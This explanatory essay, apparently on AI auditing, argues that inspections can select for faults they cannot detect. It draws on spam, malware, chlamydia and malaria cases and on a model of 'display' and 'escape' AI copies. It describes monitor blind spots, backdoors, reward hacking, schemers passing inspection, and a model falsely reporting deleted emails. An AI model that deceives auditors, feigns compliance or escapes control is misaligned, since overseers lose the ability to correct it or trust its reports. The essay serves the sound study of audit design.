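# Why audits of AI systems select for behaviors that evade the audit method

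## What does it mean to say that an audit selects for what it cannot see?

Developers train a modern AI model with an automated process that adjusts its weights, which are millions or billions of numerical parameters, until its outputs score well. Nobody can tell from the weights everything the model will do, so developers and outside bodies inspect models before and after release. An audit is an inspection of an AI system whose verdict affects whether or how people train, release or use it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word more narrowly, for rigorous third-party checks that rely on deep access to non-public information. The broader definition also includes a developer's own tests, because the developer may retrain the model based on the results.

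Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes, testing models before release, identified safety issues that the developers then addressed. But an audit that removes the faults it can detect leaves the others in place. If the surviving models influence what developers build next, undetected faults can make up a growing share of those that remain. Boris Beizer described a similar problem in software testing in a 1990 textbook, which the testing vendor testRigor quotes in *The Pesticide Paradox*. He warned that every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual."

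### What an audit reads

An auditor's access limits what they can find. In an auditing game, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams with different levels of access to the model and its data to identify the objective.

A behavioral evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs or actions in chosen situations, needs the least access. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models everyday errands in simulated apps, put them under various kinds of pressure, and compared what each model told the user with a log of what it had done. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota, deleted no email threads, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The log exposes false reports like this one, but a behavioral evaluation covers only the situations that someone thought to set up.

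A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a text. To build one, researchers collect examples with known labels (honest or deceptive, say), run them through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple statistical formula that turns those numbers into a score. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts from their errands through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained separate probes for false claims, omissions and evasive wording. Each probe scored every piece of the assistant's text, and they used the highest score for the whole transcript. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that methods based on activations detect only behavior that shows up on the data the auditor uses. A probe may therefore miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular trigger phrase switches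 on, if the text doesn't contain the trigger.

A weight audit examines a model's parameters for signs of hidden behavior. The auditor often compares a fine-tuned model, which has had extra training, with the base model it came from, because the difference shows what the extra training changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that can often pick out part of a trigger phrase as the top candidate among 49,152 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) without running the suspect model. The auditor doesn't have to guess the right situation in advance, but still has to know which patterns in a very large set of numbers amount to a fault.

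Chain-of-thought monitoring is closely related to these methods. A monitor (a person, a program or another model) reads the reasoning text a model writes before an answer or action and flags signs of misbehavior. The text is easy to read and often revealing, but it is still model output and may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

Each audit method has a blind spot, meaning the faults it cannot detect, and blind spots differ between methods. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, built small networks with four types of backdoor and tried several detectors on their weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, one hand-made statistic scored 0.93 on one type and 0.52 on another. A language model they had trained to read weights scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four. The networks had only about 2,000 parameters, so the results are weak evidence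 about large models, but they do show that one method can detect a fault that another almost always misses.

### How removal becomes selection

Selection pressure is any process that makes variants with some property more common in what people build or keep next. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's conditions for evolution, which are replication, variation and differential fitness. Because these are the only conditions, selection can also occur outside biology.

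In AI development, variation comes from different training runs, data and settings, and, within a single run, from the different responses a model tries. The audit creates differences in fitness because developers retrain, withhold or discard the variants that fail. Replication, which people tend to overlook, requires the survivors to shape the next generation, for instance because the next version starts from their weights or because engineers reuse the recipe that produced them. If the survivors have no such influence, the audit only filters the current variants and doesn't change what later ones are like.

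No one has to intend this result. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* describes genetic research on barnyard grass, a weed that spread from the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago. Rice farmers pulled up by hand whatever did not look like rice. Over hundreds of generations, they unintentionally favored a form of the weed that grows upright and has green stems, like rice, while the common form sprawls and has red stems. The mimic never became widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, where farming is mechanized. The biologist Kenneth Olsen suspects that this is because no one there weeds by eye, which would mean that the disguise depends on the inspection method.

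An experiment by Charles Ofria comes closer to software. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy faster. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then started to climb. The surviving organisms copied themselves quickly in the ordinary environment but appeared not to copy themselves at all in the test. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

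In both cases, selection acted over many generations, while a developer may release only a handful of model versions. There is therefore fair reason to doubt that audits before release could shape models as strongly as weeding shaped barnyard grass. This doubt applies much less to checks used during training, where selection happens at every update.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, 100 of them faulty. Of the faulty models, 80 have a kind of fault that the audit catches 90% of the time, and 20 have a kind it never catches.

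The audit therefore removes 72 of the 100 faulty models and leaves 28, including 8 that it missed by chance and 20 that it could never have caught. The share of faulty models that the audit cannot detect has risen from 20% (20 of 100) to 71% (20 of 28).

Now suppose the developer builds another 1,000 models that resemble the survivors. About 30 will be faulty, with the hidden kind again making up 71%. The same audit still catches 90% of the faults it can detect, but that is 26% of all the faults, down from 72%. If the pattern repeated, the audit would catch about 3% in a third round.

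The audit helped, but it became less informative. In the first round, passing it lowered the chance that a model was faulty from 10% to 3%. In the second round, passing lowered that chance only from 3% to about 2.3%, so the developer learned very little from a pass. The number of models the audit flagged fell from 72 to about 8, and anyone who watched only that number might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

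In this example, hidden faults became a much larger share of all faults, but their number rose only from 20 per 1,000 models to about 22. They would multiply only if something favored them beyond the removal of the faults the audit catches, for example if they also raised a model's score in training. Whether training pushes a model toward concealment or real improvement depends on conditions like this one. The example also assumes that the next batch resembles the survivors. If the developer instead drew every batch from the original source, the audit would keep catching 72% of faults.

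### Counting hits and false alarms

The true positive rate is the share of real faults that a detector flags. In the example, it fell from 72% to 26% even though the detector had not changed, so a rate measured on one group of models may not hold for the next. The false positive rate is the share of sound cases that the detector wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more sound cases.

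Both rates are needed to judge a detector. At one threshold, the weight-reading model of Kabra and colleagues caught 94% of backdoored networks of one type and flagged 20% of clean ones, on a test set that was half backdoored. Applied to 1,000 models of which 100 are faulty, the same rates would give 94 correct flags and 180 false ones, so about two in three flagged models would be sound. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC or AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. This is the scale from 0.5 to 1 used above.

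False alarms do more damage when a detector's output is used in training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies the use of a lie detector during training. In one version, a truthful answer that the detector wrongly flags gets the same negative reward as a flagged lie, which distorts what the model learns. The study's main measure is the undetected deception rate, the share of all responses that are deceptive and not flagged. This rate is more useful to track than the number of flags, which can fall because the model lies less or because its lies have become harder to detect. Computing it requires an independent way to identify which responses are lies. Researchers may also check the result with a detector that was held out of training.

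### Training as a form of selection

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and is then adjusted slightly to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what models pursue, treats this as selection among patterns of computation inside the model, in which whatever patterns led to the rewarded behavior gain influence. The reward is the same whatever the reason for the behavior. If a flaw in the scoring lets a model score highly without doing the task, training also strengthens that behavior, which is called reward hacking.

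Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for its next words have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits what selection can do, for good or ill.

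A slower loop runs on top of this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers test a trained model, decide whether to deploy it, and adjust the training if they dislike what they see. Ideally, according to the essay, this loop selects for the motives the developers intended, because it can penalize other motives that reward alone would favor. But it also risks selecting for models that are merely good at passing inspection, and developers who keep adjusting the training after bad results may end up teaching the model to behave well specifically in evaluations.

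Both loops run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." An audit verdict is such a measure, since "passes the audit" stands in for "is sound." Following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* lists four ways such a measure can fail. First, the measure and the goal may be only imperfectly correlated, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone ends up with some tall people who cannot play. Second, hard optimization can push a system into unusual states where the correlation no longer holds. Third, the measure and the goal may merely share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative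 answers may be both longer and better, yet selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Fourth, the model may manipulate the measure. The same paper says its models were too weak for this to be expected and warns that its results might break down with stronger ones.

Pushing a measure too far may be useless for the goal or actively harmful to it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

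### Missing, selecting and evading

People often say that a model "evaded" an audit when they could mean any of three quite different things.

The audit may simply have missed the fault, either because the fault lay in the blind spot or because the test was unlucky, as with the 8 detectable faults that went undetected in the example. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly excludes a model that passes a test and then does worse on unfamiliar inputs. This is not concealment, because nothing in the model responds to being tested.

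Selection for the blind spot happens across many models or many training steps. It changes which variants remain. No single model has to behave differently because an audit exists, just as no single stalk of barnyard grass had to.

Strategic evasion requires a system that anticipates the audit and acts accordingly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls an AI a "schemer" if it wants to be deployed in order to serve some further goal. The essay argues that schemers are notably less likely to fail inspection, since failing would keep them from being deployed, although a schemer might still misjudge its situation and fail, or developers' tools might be good enough to detect it. If developers cannot reliably identify competent schemers, their inspections may also select for them.

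In principle, these explanations predict different results. If an audit simply misses some faults, it should miss about the same proportion in every fresh, unselected batch. If selection is the cause, that proportion should grow from round to round, but only where what passes the audit shapes the next round. A strategic system could evade its first audit, and its behavior should change with its beliefs about being watched.

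The last sign is hard to interpret. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behavior in training can come from different motives and lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. A system can also behave differently inside and outside a test without having any beliefs about it, as Ofria's organisms did. Ferrara deals with this by leaving intent out of the definition of a "defeat device", a term borrowed from the Volkswagen emissions case. Ferrara applies the term to any AI system that responds to signs of a test with an undeclared change in behavior that improves its result, whether an engineer built that response in or training produced it. An auditor who has only the test results may not be able to establish more than that.

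## Has this happened to spam filters, malware scanners and medical tests?

Spam filters, malware scanners and diagnostic tests have all at some point made the things they miss more common. A filter determines which emails reach an inbox, a scanner determines which programs run, and a diagnostic test determines which infections doctors treat. Spammers and malware writers studied the detectors and deliberately worked around them. Bacteria and parasites can't do that, so the medical cases are a better test of whether removing what is detected is enough by itself to make what is missed more common.

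### Spam

A word-based Bayesian filter learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It counts how often each word appears in the two groups. If "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by ten. The filter starts from the overall odds and multiplies in the ratio for each word or, equivalently, adds up the logarithms:

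log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Computer scientists call this method "naive Bayes" because it treats words as if they occurred independently of each other. They don't, but the method works well anyway.

Suppose there is one spam message for every five legitimate ones. A message containing "free" (ten times as common in spam) and "click" (eight times as common) has odds of 16 to 1 in favor of spam. Adding "seminar", a word ten times as common in legitimate mail, lowers the odds to 1.6 to 1.

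Whether to block a message at those odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (*Adversarial Classification*, 2004) gave a filter 1 point for each correct decision and took away 1 point for each spam message it let through. They took away 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked, since losing a real email is much worse than seeing an advertisement. With a penalty of 10, the filter should block only messages with spam odds above 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds have to exceed about 500 to 1. Even at the lowest penalty, adding "seminar" to the example message would get it delivered instead of blocked.

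Spam filters did well at first. Then, as Dalvi and colleagues recount, spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. Filter makers adjusted, and spammers moved on to other tricks. Researchers already had methods for data that change over time, but those methods assume that the classifier doesn't cause the change, and spam was changing because of the filters.

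Dalvi and colleagues therefore modeled spam as a game. The spammer gains something from each spam message that gets through and loses something with each change to a message. Disguising a message is worthwhile only if the spammer would lose less from the changes needed to get it through than they would gain. A spammer also won't edit an advertisement so heavily that it stops selling the product. For each innocent-looking message, the filter can add up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and block the message if the total is high enough.

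The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The results below are for the lowest penalty for blocking real mail.

| What the simulated spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expected disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 of 481 | 94 of 481 |
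| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The ordinary filter went from catching 80% of spam to catching none, without any change to the filter itself. The filter designed to handle disguised spam recovered nearly all of the loss when the spammer could only add text. That result is close to a best case, because the simulation gave the spammer perfect information about the ordinary filter and gave the new filter an exact model of how the spammer would respond. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real opponents are unlikely to know this much about each other.

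The new filter's record on legitimate mail also depended on these assumptions. When the spammer could add words, the new filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked 2. The simulated spammer disguised nearly everything, so a message that still looked like obvious spam was probably legitimate. If a real spammer had stopped disguising messages, some of that spam could have got through.

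When the game continued for many rounds, it never settled down. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them until the filter stopped associating them with spam, and started using them again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, but the filter designed to account for disguise did better than the ordinary one in every round.

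Dalvi and colleagues also trained their filters on one collection of email and tested them on another, with different topics and a different share of spam. The filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained and tested on the same collection, so almost all the damage in these experiments came from the spammer's response to the filter.

Spam never went away, but email remained usable, partly because mail providers retrain their filters often. Each message a user marks as spam gives the provider a new labeled example, so a disguise that works today may count against the sender next week. Providers also stopped relying on the words alone. They track how much spam has come from each internet address and domain, and they are wary of senders with no history. A spammer can easily reword a message, but building a good record takes time, and one large campaign can ruin it. Finally, providers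 made sending more expensive by requiring senders to prove which domain they were writing from, limiting how much new accounts could send, and closing abusive ones. A spammer earns very little per message, so even small costs matter. It is hard to tell how much each measure contributed, because providers used them together. In the terms of the game, though, reputation and sending limits both make it more expensive to pass as legitimate.

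### Malware

Early virus scanners compared files with a list of signatures, sequences of bytes taken from known viruses. This worked well against exact copies, so malware that varied between copies became more common. Scanner makers added heuristics, rules that score a file on suspicious features even if nobody has seen that file before. Heuristics favored programs that look unremarkable in storage and assemble their working code only when they run. Behavioral analysis runs the program in a closed environment and records what it does. This favored programs that do nothing harmful until some condition holds, like the digital organisms in Charles Ofria's experiment that appeared not to copy themselves during the test.

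Each of these methods gave malware writers a reason to write the kind of malware it couldn't detect, but all of them still have some use. Scanners still include signatures, for example, because they catch old malware with little computation.

Scanners also have a theoretical limit. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that infects other programs, and shows that no procedure can correctly identify all of them. Suppose a detector, D, always finishes and always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program, P, that runs D on P and infects other programs only if D reports that P is not a virus. D is wrong either way, because P infects nothing if D reports that it is a virus, and infects other programs if D reports that it is not. Cohen (1987), in the journal paper *Computer Viruses*, presents this work alongside experiments and argues that a complete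 defense is infeasible in large classes of systems.

Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists several others in malware analysis, including detecting when a program unpacks hidden code and detecting behavior that depends on a trigger. Scanner makers ran into roughly these problems as they moved from signatures to behavioral analysis.

Cohen's result rules out only a detector that is never wrong. A detector could still be right about almost every program that people actually write. A scanner could also catch every virus if it sometimes flagged harmless programs. For example, a scanner that flags every program misses no viruses. The result also doesn't show how common undetectable programs are, which depends on selection pressure, meaning whether anyone gains by writing them.

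How well scanners keep up in practice is a matter for measurement, and the published measurements were often too optimistic. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined classifiers for Android malware, some of which had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines the true positive rate (recall) with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

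F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Pendlebury and colleagues argue that two mistakes commonly inflate malware classifiers' test scores. The first is to mix apps from several years and split them at random into training and test sets. The classifier then learns from apps that appeared later than some of those in the test, which no real scanner can do. The second is to test on an unrealistic proportion of malware. A classifier that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 score of 0.95 if half the apps in the test are malicious. If only one in ten is malicious, its score falls to 0.79 because a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

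They built a testing framework that avoids both mistakes and used it to reassess three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Researchers can also use the framework to compare ways of slowing the decay. One is active learning, in which experts label a few well-chosen new apps and the classifier retrains on them. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

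This is good evidence that malware detectors decay, but weaker evidence that selection causes the decay. Android itself changes, harmless apps start using new features, and criminals take up new kinds of fraud for reasons unrelated to scanners. Any of these changes would also make an old classifier less accurate. Researchers can't separate the causes because they have no recent malware written by people who never had to worry about scanners.

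### A chlamydia variant in Sweden

Infections come much closer to providing such a comparison. *Chlamydia trachomatis* is a sexually transmitted bacterium that often causes no symptoms, so doctors rely on laboratory tests to find it. In the mid-2000s, most Swedish counties used tests from Abbott or Roche, which looked for one stretch of DNA on the bacterium's plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from its chromosome. Other counties used a test from Becton Dickinson, which looked for a different stretch.

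In 2006, chlamydia cases in Halland County unexpectedly fell by 25%. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* recounts how two researchers responded by running samples through both the county's usual Abbott test and a test with a different target. In 13% of the samples, only the second test found chlamydia. The chlamydia in those samples was missing 377 letters of DNA, including the part that the Abbott and Roche tests detect.

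The counties had chosen their tests before anyone knew about the variant, so comparing them is almost as good as an experiment. In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) measured the share of chlamydia tests that were positive in the first half of each year. The share fell from 7.8% in 2004 to 7.5% in 2005 and 6.7% in 2006 in counties with Abbott or Roche tests, but hardly changed in counties with the Becton Dickinson test (7.9%, 7.8% and 7.8%).

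Herrmann and colleagues then used additional tests to look for the variant in samples from 12 counties. It made up between 20% and 64% of chlamydia infections in the eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and between 7% and 19% in the counties that had used Becton Dickinson's.

The variant probably spread because the test missed it. Patients with an ordinary strain tested positive and got antibiotics, and the clinic tried to reach their sexual partners, while patients with the variant tested negative and could go on infecting people. The variant didn't have to change to spread this way, and apparently it changed very little. Of 48 samples, 46 had identical DNA at every site the researchers compared, which suggests that the variant had spread recently from a single origin.

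The difference between counties may have other causes. The variant's share was highest in Dalarna, where Herrmann and colleagues think it may have been present for longer. They also could not rule out that it had some further advantage over ordinary strains. A large advantage should have let the variant keep its share of chlamydia infections after laboratories switched to tests that could detect it, but its share fell. In two counties that had used Roche tests, it fell from 56% in 2007 to 6.5% in 2015. In two counties that had used Becton Dickinson's test all along, it fell from 19% to 5.2%.

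Anyone who saw only the Swedish test results would have thought chlamydia was in decline. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006. Reported cases reached a record high in 2007, with the new tests in use.

Abbott and Roche both released tests with a second DNA target in 2008, but other tests could still miss some strains. In 2019, Unemo, Hansen and colleagues reported in *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* that a different mutation had allowed chlamydia to escape the Aptima Combo 2 test. The test had missed 2 of 158 cases in Örebro County, Sweden, over about ten weeks.

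### Malaria parasites without HRP2

A rapid malaria test shows a line on a strip if a drop of blood contains a certain parasite protein. For *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes most malaria deaths, the protein is usually HRP2. Some parasites have lost the gene for HRP2 and survive without it. Many of the tests also react to a similar protein, HRP3, so parasites missing both genes are the most likely to go undetected.

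In *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021), Feleke, Reichert and colleagues studied 12,572 people who came to health facilities near Ethiopia's borders with symptoms of malaria. Each person took two rapid tests that detect the parasite protein HRP2, one of which also detects a second parasite protein. The researchers then checked a subset of the samples genetically. They estimated that tests relying on HRP2 would miss 9.7% of *P. falciparum* infections because the parasites lack the gene for that protein, ranging from 1.1% in the Gambella region to 14.9% in Tigray.

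Testing may have helped parasites without the HRP2 gene spread in Ethiopia, where health workers are supposed to confirm malaria with a test before they treat it. Parasites that the test misses are more likely to survive and spread. The parasites' DNA fits this explanation. When a mutation spreads quickly, the DNA next to it spreads too, and sexual reproduction has little time to shuffle that DNA with other parasites'. Parasites with the mutation then share a long, nearly identical stretch. Feleke and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means that all the parasites compared are identical. Among parasites without the HRP2 gene, the value was still 0.968 at the far end of a stretch of 28,000 DNA letters. Among parasites with the gene, the similarity disappeared within a short distance.

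The HRP3 gene showed no such pattern. Feleke and colleagues infer that parasites lost it earlier, on several occasions, and for reasons other than testing, since a parasite that still makes HRP2 should test positive even without HRP3. But once many parasites had no HRP3, losing HRP2 as well was enough to make them undetectable by the test.

These parasites existed before HRP2 tests were in wide use, so testing had existing variation to act on. In *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009*, Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 74 samples from that earlier period. Two lacked both genes, and another 21 lacked only the gene for HRP3. The sample is small and comes from other parts of Ethiopia, so nobody can calculate a rate of increase from it.

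Neighboring Eritrea had used HRP2 tests since 2006. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* describes conditions there as ideal for selection, because health workers consistently tested before treating and patients generally took their medicine. All but one of the HRP2-negative parasites in that study belonged to a single closely related group. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that in early 2016, 81% of parasites at one Eritrean hospital and 42% at another lacked both genes. Eritrea withdrew the tests later that year.

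In 2019, Mihreteab and colleagues found that 9.4% of 715 samples lacked the HRP2 gene and 7.6% lacked both HRP2 and HRP3. These shares are much lower than those from 2016, but the samples came from different places because the two hospitals sampled in 2016 had too few malaria patients to contribute any. In the one zone with earlier genetic data, the share without HRP2 fell from 10.8% in 2013–2014 to 6.4%. Parasites without the gene may have become less common after the tests were withdrawn, but differences in sampling and laboratory methods could also explain much of the change.

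Losing HRP2 appears to make the parasite slightly less able to spread. Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, fitted a model of malaria transmission to surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia. They estimated that parasites without the gene contribute 96.4% as much to new infections each day as ordinary parasites do. That should make them rarer in the absence of testing, but they can still become more common if testing gets enough people with ordinary parasites treated.

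This may also help explain why the problem is so uneven. In the model, how common malaria is mattered most. Selection for parasites without the gene became notably stronger where fewer than about 20% of children aged 2 to 10 had parasites visible in their blood under a microscope. Where malaria is very common, people often carry several strains at once. A single ordinary strain can then turn the test positive, and the treatment also reaches the parasites the test can't detect.

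Some evidence suggests that testing doesn't always lead quickly to evasion. Kenya introduced HRP2 malaria tests nationwide in 2012. *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* (Kivecu, Mobegi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 93 samples from 2003–2005 lacked the HRP2 gene, and only 1 of 224 samples from 2013–2017 did. The HRP2 test missed 21 infections that a test for another protein caught, but 20 of those involved parasites with both genes intact. Those 20 were ordinary misses, perhaps caused by too few parasites in the blood, and were unrelated to selection.

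Watson and colleagues note that parasites without these genes emerged in parts of Peru that had never relied on HRP2 tests. *Local variability in Pfhrp2 and Pfhrp3 gene deletions prevalence* pooled surveys from around the world and found that 35% of parasites in the Americas lacked the HRP2 gene, compared with 9% in Africa and 3% in Asia, although results varied enormously between studies. Something other than testing must therefore be able to favor the loss. Feleke and colleagues suggest, for example, that these parasites may cause milder illness, so people carrying them are less likely to seek treatment. The case that testing drove the spread is strong for the Horn of Africa, but finding such parasites in a country doesn't show that testing is the cause.

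The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) recommends that countries switch to other tests when missing HRP2 genes cause more than 5% of cases to go undetected. According to WHO's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition*, more than 40 countries have reported parasites missing these genes, but only a few have reached levels that require a switch. In parts of the Horn of Africa, the tests have missed up to 80% of cases. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* found that a rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections in the Ethiopian town of Mizan Aman.

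At the 5% threshold, an HRP2 test can still catch most infections, so a country that follows the rule gives up a test that seems to work. Acting early makes sense because missed cases could become more common if countries used only HRP2 tests. Watson and colleagues modeled this scenario, assuming the missing gene already caused 1% of cases to go undetected. In the model, at least one region in 73 of 106 countries reached 5% within 20 years, and some regions took less than six.

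For a long time, countries that needed to switch tests had few good alternatives. In April 2026, WHO approved three new tests that detect LDH, a protein the parasite cannot easily do without. Mail providers made a similar change when they began to judge senders by reputation, since both methods rely on something that is hard to give up or fake.

### What carries over to AI models

The four cases differ in ways that affect how well they predict what will happen with AI.

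| | Who or what adapts | How fast | Feedback | Cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spammers, on purpose | As fast as someone can rewrite a message | Whether messages arrive and bring in money | Very low for wording, higher for reputation |
| Malware | Malware authors, on purpose | As fast as someone can release a new version | Whether the program gets past scanners | Extra work, and the program must still do its job |
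| Chlamydia | No one; the variant spreads when patients go untreated | A few years | Only survival and spread | Apparently small |
| Malaria | No one; the parasites spread when patients go untreated | Ten years or less in Eritrea; almost no change after five in Kenya | Only survival and spread | About 4% less transmission per day |

The bacteria and parasites, like the barnyard grass, had no goals and knew nothing of the detector, so audits can select for hidden faults even if an AI model isn't scheming. This selection requires that the hidden variants already exist, as they did in Ethiopia in 2009. Similarly, reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model produces at least occasionally.

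How closely AI resembles each case depends on how developers use the audit. A single pass or fail on a finished model gives very little feedback, which is closer to the chlamydia case. If developers use a detector's score as a training reward, it gives feedback on every response, which is much more than a spammer gets from a campaign. Training can also involve many thousands of updates, so the ten years it took malaria parasites is a poor guide to how long evasion would take to emerge in training.

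AI developers control what gets copied, whereas a health ministry cannot decide which parasites reproduce and a mail provider cannot edit a spammer's drafts. A developer can return to an earlier version of a model, refuse to build on one that failed, or keep a detector out of training. This makes selection for hidden faults much easier to prevent in AI than in medicine, provided the developer is willing to accept the drawbacks.

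That control weakens once other people build on a model. The Swedish variant accounted for 7% to 19% of chlamydia infections even in counties that used the Becton Dickinson test, which could detect it, probably because people carried it in from elsewhere. Similarly, a company that audits carefully could inherit faults by starting from a model that someone else had audited badly. The company might still notice those faults, as these counties noticed the variant, because its own audit might not miss the same things.

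AI auditors' biggest disadvantage is that they often have no independent way to find out what they missed. Email users can see the spam in their inboxes. Malaria researchers can check a rapid test against the parasite's genes. In Halland, a second test showed within a single set of samples that the first one was failing. AI auditors have no equally reliable second test for many faults that worry developers most, such as a tendency to deceive.

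## When does inspection produce real improvement, and when concealment?

An audit that penalizes detected faults favors both models that lack the faults and models that have them but escape detection. Which group grows depends on how much a model gives up to pass in each way. Lo and Zhao (2026) work this out in a small model of selection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

### Four ways to respond to a penalty

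Lo and Zhao treat AI systems as a population of copies. Each copy earns resources, such as revenue, which pay for more copies in the next round of training and deployment. Humans inspect the copies and hold back those they judge to be self-directed, for example by giving them less computing power. Like the barnyard grass, the copies don't have to plan anything.

There are four types:

- Self-directed copies put everything they earn into their own replication.
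- Compliant copies provide a real service to humans, which costs them a fraction *c* of their growth.
- Display copies are self-directed but pay a cost *c_D* to look compliant.
- Escape copies pay a cost *c_E* to replicate outside the channels that humans control.

A type's growth factor is the number of copies in the next round for each copy in this one. For a self-directed copy that nobody penalizes, it is *m*. The penalty π is the fraction of growth that a copy loses if inspectors judge it to be self-directed, and ε is the chance that they judge a copy wrongly. The growth factors are:

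self-directed: m × [1 − (1 − ε)π]

compliant: m × (1 − c)(1 − επ)

display: m × (1 − c_D)

escape: m × (1 − c_E)

Inspectors catch most self-directed copies, but they also penalize some compliant ones by mistake. Display and escape copies have disadvantages of their own, but they are never penalized.

Compliance grows faster than self-direction when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain π gives a lower bound on the penalty:

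π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

Compliance must also grow faster than the cheaper of display and escape, so (1 − c)(1 − επ) has to be greater than 1 − min(c_D, c_E). Solving for π gives an upper bound:

π < [min(c_D, c_E) − c] / [ε(1 − c)]

Lo and Zhao illustrate this with costs of 0.10 for compliance, 0.15 for display and 0.20 for escape, and an error rate of 10%. The lower bound is then 0.10 / 0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper bound is 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.556. The table shows growth as a percentage of *m* at three penalties.

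| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% (fastest) | 73% | 19% |
| Compliant | 89.1% | 87.3% (fastest) | 81.9% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% (fastest) |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In this example, a disguise costs more than real compliance. If it cost less, the upper bound would be below zero and no penalty could make compliance the better choice.

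### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

A penalty of 0.9 nearly eliminates open self-direction. But inspectors wrongly flag 10% of compliant copies, so compliant copies lose an average of 9% of their growth to false alarms, on top of the 10% they lose by complying. Display copies lose 15% regardless of the penalty. Past a certain point, raising the penalty therefore slows the growth of compliant copies without affecting the disguised display copies.

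The range of useful penalties shrinks quickly as inspectors make more mistakes. With the same costs, the formulas give these ranges:

| Error rate | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| 1% | Anything above 0.10 |
| 5% | Anything above 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.12 to 0.56 |
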